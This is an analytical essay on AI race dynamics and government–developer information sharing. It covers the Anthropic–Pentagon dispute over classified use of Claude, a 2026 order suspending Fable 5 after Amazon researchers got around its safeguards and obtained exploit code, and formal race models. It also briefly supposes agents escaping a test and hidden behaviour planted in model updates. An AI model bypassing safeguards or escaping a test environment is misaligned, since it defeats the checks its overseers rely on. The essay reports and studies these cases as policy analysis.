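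Warnings that don't come with a product are easier to study, and documentary evidence suggests that they can encourage the development they warn about. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in an email later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." They founded OpenAI with others that December. In 2023, Altman wrote on X that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Altman was probably partly teasing Yudkowsky, but the email is stronger evidence that fear of what AI might do in the wrong hands was one reason for founding a company that went on to build it.

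In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, but he had incorporated the AI company xAI about two weeks before it came out, so the letter can't have prompted him to start the company. It evidently didn't lead him to abandon it.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the US and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. There seems to be no comparable experiment on developers, investors or officials, and no survey that reliably shows whether warnings have made them slow down, spend more or copy what they were warned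 about. Individual cases show that all three can happen, but nobody can yet say which is most common.

Some of these effects would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could show investors a description of an imaginary model, include a safety warning for a randomly chosen half of them, and ask each how much they would invest. Before an announcement, a company could record what it expects rivals and governments to do, then check a year later whether it was right.

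### Whether others would have done it anyway

Altman's email makes one of the industry's oldest arguments, that restraint by one developer changes little because somebody else will go ahead. OpenAI made a milder version of it in 2019, when it noted that determined people could replicate GPT-2 without its help. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the argument to hacking, saying that open-weight models are now good enough that it is too late to keep these abilities from criminals. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress. That view also supports the argument, because a company that makes its model better at programming may also make it better at hacking without intending to.

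The opposing argument is that a leading developer's releases set the pace for everyone. The Justice Department made a similar argument about ChatGPT's effect on Google, and the CSIS analysts say that developers drive the speed of the technology and the policy debate. Anthropic has acted on this argument. In 2023 it said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but had held it back because it did not want to speed up progress in AI.

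OpenAI launched ChatGPT only a few months after that decision, so Anthropic's restraint did not keep capable chatbots from the public for long, which supports the first argument. But Google also had a chatbot and was in no hurry to release it until ChatGPT became popular, which supports the second. Both arguments are partly true, and the useful disagreement is about how many months of difference a release or a delay makes.

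The best evidence of whether a launch made rivals hurry would be their plans from just before it. If their release dates stay the same afterwards, the launch changed little; if a product planned for next year appears next month, it probably changed a lot. Formal models of races can show when a company would benefit from hurrying, but only documents like these can show that a company did hurry. Companies won't share these plans with each other, and there are legal reasons why they shouldn't, but a court or a regulator could obtain them.

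Another test would compare how quickly rivals match abilities that a company has announced with how quickly they match ones it has kept quiet. If both take equally long, the announcements probably aren't driving the rivals' work.

The effect of withholding a model also depends on who would have used it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that developers deciding whether to release a model's weights should list the groups affected and estimate how likely each is to get the model's abilities with and without the release. Withholding a model may barely affect a government with its own hackers, while a small-time criminal may have to wait until someone publishes an equally good open-weight model.

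In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models of mid-2026 performed about as well at hacking as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. None of the open-weight models AISI tested had matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the gap might be different for such a large jump in capability. Restraint by the leading companies therefore delays the criminal by several months, provided that all of them show it.

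## What governments see of classified use and rival programmes

Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that the US military also used it in its Iran campaign, inside Maven, a mission-control platform from the contractor Palantir. If an analyst asked Claude to summarise reports on a building and a missile hit it the next day, the Pentagon could have a record of both events, but Anthropic would have neither. A *classified deployment* (use of a model on government networks whose contents are secret) deprives a developer of the usage records that are normally its quickest evidence.

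Governments may also know things about foreign AI programmes that developers can only guess at. A company deciding whether a delay would make any difference has to estimate how close its rivals are, while intelligence agencies can investigate this with satellites, informants and intercepted messages.

### What developers can monitor, audit or refuse

At a court hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's lawyer said the company cannot change how Claude works, or who can use it, once it is running on government systems. The government's lawyer did not dispute this, according to S&P Global. In a written declaration that Wired reported that month, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company can't see what military users type and can update the model only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider.

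OpenAI described its own classified agreement in a statement on 28 February 2026. The Information reported the terms of Google's agreement in April, and Reuters relayed the report.

| Company | Permitted use | What the company can check | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In dispute: it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons | Nothing that users type on classified systems | To sign new terms or supply new versions |
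| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with stated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | Runs its own classifiers on a cloud service; some of its staff have security clearances | It says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose; the contract says the model "should not be used" for the same two purposes without proper human oversight | No right to audit use was reported | No veto over lawful operational decisions; it must help adjust safety filters on request |

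OpenAI has the best chance, in theory, of noticing misuse, but a classifier can check only the request, not the legal authority behind it. A request to list every phone that visited 500 addresses looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters. The classifier also can't detect what an officer did with the answer. A cleared employee who recognised a problem could not lawfully describe it to most colleagues, so the engineers who train the next model might never hear about it.

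Before delivering a model, all three companies can train it to refuse certain requests. This works without any monitoring, but on a network like the one Ramasamy described, the developer wouldn't learn how often the model refused or whether users got around the refusals.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. An administration official then told Axios that someone at Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's use in the raid, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon or raising concerns with partners outside routine technical conversations.

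The two accounts conflict, and no public record settles which is right. But the episode shows that a developer has few ways to find out about classified use. It can ask a contractor, but the contractor may not be allowed to answer, and the customer may treat the question as a sign of disloyalty.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, while Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

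The Pentagon argues that elected officials and military law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. In a filing described by The Jerusalem Post, the Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon uncertain about how it could use Claude, and might disable military systems during operations. It said the designation was made because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of the company's views on AI safety. At the March hearing, the government's lawyer argued that Anthropic might manipulate a future software update.

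Anthropic argues that the law permits more than the company is willing to support. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could assemble such records into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

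The government's fear about updates is reasonable for any AI supplier, because nobody can yet inspect a model's parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. But a contract dispute is weak evidence that a particular supplier would hide something in an update. The judge, Rita Lin, wondered aloud why questioning the Pentagon should lead to suspicion of a "kill switch". Anthropic's best answer to the charge of sabotage was that it had no access to the deployed model. Without that access, it also could not have checked whether the military was respecting its two exceptions, even if the Pentagon had agreed to them.

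The courts have split because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. DW reported that Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March, though she accepted that the government could choose not to use Claude. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August she ruled the designation "unlawful retaliation". She wrote in her 59-page ruling, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the government may not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic’s critique of the Administration’s views". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a security risk.

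On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found the Pentagon had enough reason to consider further integration of Claude into its systems a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

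These rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier. They don't establish what the military did with Claude or whether anyone was harmed. A contract could help answer those questions by letting cleared inspectors, from the company or a neutral body, count how often users asked for each kind of help. The Pentagon could then tell Anthropic, for example, that 3 per cent of requests concerned people in the United States, while keeping the details of every operation secret.

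### Inspectors general, Congress and military reports

People inside the government can sometimes examine classified use that the developer can't see. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 150 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible and attributed the strike to outdated information about the target. More than 120 House Democrats asked Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, whether AI had helped select the target.

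Outdated information could have led to the strike with or without AI. If an officer copied an old entry from a database, the model may have played no part. If a model summarised the entry and an officer trusted the summary, AI was involved, but the officer might have made the same mistake reading the original. To tell which happened, an investigator would need Maven's logs, the version of the database used that day and the officers' account of what they read, none of which Anthropic has.

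*Inspectors general* are officials who investigate their own departments. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and interview staff, and is probably the official best placed to compare a model's logs with what happened on the ground. In 2022 that office published a redacted evaluation of how the Pentagon managed its contracts for Project Maven, the programme behind the present system. However, the head of the Pentagon can stop an investigation on national security grounds, and must notify Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

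Congressional committees can hold secret briefings, call witnesses and withhold funding. Members can learn things a developer may not, but they usually depend on the Pentagon to tell them which questions to ask, and they can't pass classified answers on to the developer. A public letter like the one about Minab mostly works by making it awkward to stay silent.

Military personnel must also report suspected violations of the laws of war, and military rules call for assessments when an operation may have harmed civilians. These reports start from the injury, so they can identify harm that would not show up in a log. But an assessment may record the aircraft, weapon and unit but not the software that helped choose the target. Adding the AI model and its version to the form would let investigators compare strikes planned with and without AI. The comparison would still be difficult, because commanders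 may use AI more for urgent or complicated targets, where mistakes are more likely anyway.

None of these channels was built to inform developers. To help Anthropic or OpenAI, an inspector general would have to send them a declassified summary that describes the fault but not the operation. For example, an engineer told that "the model treated undated records as current" could test for that fault without learning where it happened.

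### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also have a secret concern about a publicly sold model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

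Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the administration feared the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia and be used in cyberattacks. The order stated this fear but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details, and that officials had described a possible *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) only verbally.

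Four separate allegations came out over the following days, mostly through unnamed officials.

| Allegation | Who made it | Response | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon, to the government | Anthropic agreed, but called the bypass narrow | Strong that it worked; its danger is disputed |
| Amodei refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model | David Sacks, a White House adviser | A person familiar with Anthropic said it had 90 minutes' notice and no earlier word of a security threat | No published record of the calls |
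| A Glasswing member had ties to China | Officials, through the press | Anthropic removed its access; the company denied any ties | Business links, but none to misuse of the model |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | One unnamed person | Anthropic said the White House never raised it | None |

The first allegation is the best documented. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for two weeks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) then reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

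If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't already get. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but others could repeat them fairly cheaply. About 100 security professionals also signed a letter calling for the controls to be lifted. But a bypass that unlocks a harmless task might be a first step towards one that unlocks a dangerous task, and officials who had just heard about this one could not know how much it unlocked.

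The second allegation depends on private conversations. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites Politico's report that Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was not a full jailbreak. Officials said they had spent hours asking for cooperation. Both accounts could be accurate if the company heard about a technical fault on Thursday or Friday but did not hear the words "national security" until just before the order arrived.

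The story about China started before Fable 5 was released to the public. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic showed the administration a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add to Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. According to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which also cites the Post, Anthropic took several days to name those others, and officials began to consider export controls during the delay.

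One of them was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that the company had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million in revenue there in 2024, though its parent group has large Chinese interests. The White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately.

The fourth allegation may be a vaguer version of the third. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had used Mythos, but said it was unclear which group or how. Nolan's summary of the same report added that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, a claim that does not appear in Albergotti's article. Readers, and perhaps some officials, could easily have mistaken a case involving one South Korean phone company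 for a Chinese intrusion.

After seeing Amazon's report, Anthropic was able to train a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

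Anthropic had no comparable information with which to investigate the suspicion about China. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so it could have searched its records if the government had supplied an account name, a date or a few of the prompts. But if officials take six weeks to decide what they can reveal, the records needed to confirm or refute the suspicion may be gone.

The order may also have made companies less willing to share information with the government. Anthropic got into trouble partly over a list that it had itself handed over. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with officials. Anthropic responded by promising to share more, including notifying the government of significant jailbreaks, sharing its threat reports before publication and giving officials earlier access to new models.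 These promises don't cover what the government will tell Anthropic.

The US already has a procedure for deciding whether to share secret technical knowledge, called the *vulnerabilities equities process*. When an agency such as the NSA finds a flaw in commercial software, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. The NSA has said that it discloses about nine in ten of the flaws it finds, but withholding the rest can do harm. It reportedly used one flaw in Windows for more than five years before warning Microsoft in 2017, after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Criminals and North Korean hackers soon used the tool in worldwide attacks. A similar process for jailbreaks would at least make one group of officials responsible for deciding what to tell a developer, and when.

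### Estimating what rivals can do

Much of what governments know about Chinese AI comes from models that anyone can download. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models against four American ones. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

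CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But DeepSeek had published the weights, so outsiders can check the results. The more important limitation is that a published model gives only a lower bound on what its maker can do, because outsiders can't tell from it whether the laboratory is keeping a better one secret.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was roughly six months behind, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The UK AI Security Institute later found that open-weight models trailed by a similar four to seven months at hacking. Both figures come from comparing products, so their agreement is weak evidence about secret programmes.

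Large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling and power equipment is visible in satellite images. Analysts can learn a lot about a site from these images, but not what its computers are working on. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An estimate for one site doesn't show how much capacity a whole country can use, because about 14 sites like Horinger would match Colossus 2, and Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad.

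Developers sometimes know more about rival programmes than their governments do. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month. Officials can learn from these reports which abilities a rival is trying to copy. But the companies making the reports benefit when Washington acts against their competitors, and only they hold the account records.

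The US government has made the reverse claim, also without showing its evidence. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and using shell companies to get around chip controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had acquired its chips lawfully. The official may have had excellent intelligence, but a developer hearing the claim could not tell whether it was a guess. If the developer trains its next model faster in response, an intelligence error can make its own product riskier.

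### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the *missile gap*.

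*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the US was actually ahead by 1961, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. That September, photographs from the first spy satellites helped American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was much closer but still too high. The US continued its build-up anyway and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

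Two features of this error could easily recur with AI. Khrushchev wanted to be overestimated, much as a company or country may exaggerate its next model to attract money or respect. The highest American estimates came from the Air Force, which would get a larger budget if they were true. So if a government tells a developer that a rival is about to overtake it, the developer should ask who made the estimate and what they would gain from it.

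Even a correct estimate of a rival's programme may come too late to affect a government's decisions. The US started its atomic bomb project largely because it feared a German one. Late in 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed and the work continued.

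### Why knowing a rival's position can make a race riskier

It seems obvious that better information would have made the missile race safer. A short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argues that in a race to build AI, it can do the opposite. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which is a number drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a *safety effort* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

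score = capability − safety effort

and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to its safety effort, and otherwise causes a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

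Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can just overtake it by choosing *s* − Δ, which is also its payoff from winning. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It won't bother to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the highest safety the leader can afford is

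*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader takes so few precautions that a disaster has an 80 per cent chance. With a gap of 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can assume it is probably ahead and take more care. Only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When µ is large, an all-weak field is much less common than a close race between the top two. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1.

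| Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern, which depends on how hostile the teams are, "the curse of too much information". If enmity falls to 0.5 and µ is 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with full information and 56 per cent with private information, so openness becomes safer. Lower enmity generally reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it.

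### A race in which luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this model but drop the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version, two states compete, and the first one's chance of winning is

exp(*m* × score₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × score₁) + exp(*m* × score₂)]

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is *decisiveness*. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if *m* is 6, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. When *m* becomes infinite, the highest score always wins, as in the older model.

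When luck matters a lot, a state gains very little by cutting corners, so both states are careful. As *m* falls, two close rivals who know each other's positions quickly start cutting fewer corners, because a small lead no longer decides the outcome. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly. In the paper's main example, where µ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is therefore safer than private information when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

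The papers thus disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether a small lead guarantees victory. Hostility and the importance of skill also matter in both. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, each side has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger.

Their historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They use only one race for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The missile gap also fits the model badly. The model assumes that states without information about a rival still have correct beliefs about how likely each capability is, but American officials had a wrong estimate, encouraged by Soviet boasting. The result for public information assumes that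 what states learn is true, so it doesn't apply to boasts or leaks that nobody can check.

Neither paper establishes how decisive the race for AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. Much of recent AI fits that description, since developers improve models partly by adding computing power, and high decisiveness would favour secrecy. But both papers assume that there is one prize to win, and so far a small lead has not won anyone a final prize, because rivals have often matched leading models within months.

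States may also have choices other than racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the competition as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. The most valuable information is then about a rival's intentions, and evidence that the rival is holding back would lower the risk even if the two were equally advanced. But that evidence would persuade nobody unless inspectors could detect a secret programme.

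### Telling a rival about an accident

Governments could share information about AI accidents without giving away much about which country is ahead. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the US announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. A warning that agents had escaped from a test through a shared software store, for example, could help a Chinese laboratory check its own systems while revealing little about how good the American model was.

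Governments have often preferred to hide military accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence soon suspected the laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. An accidental attack by an AI agent would be easier to deny, because a foreign government that saw it might not be able to tell whose agent was responsible.

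Earlier agreements suggest that it helps to define clearly which events require a warning. Since 1971 the US and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have been required to tell each other immediately about an accident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. It is much less clear which AI incidents would qualify. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold. Each government would also have to hear about an incident from its own developers before it could warn the other. Warnings also work only if the other government is willing to talk. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined.
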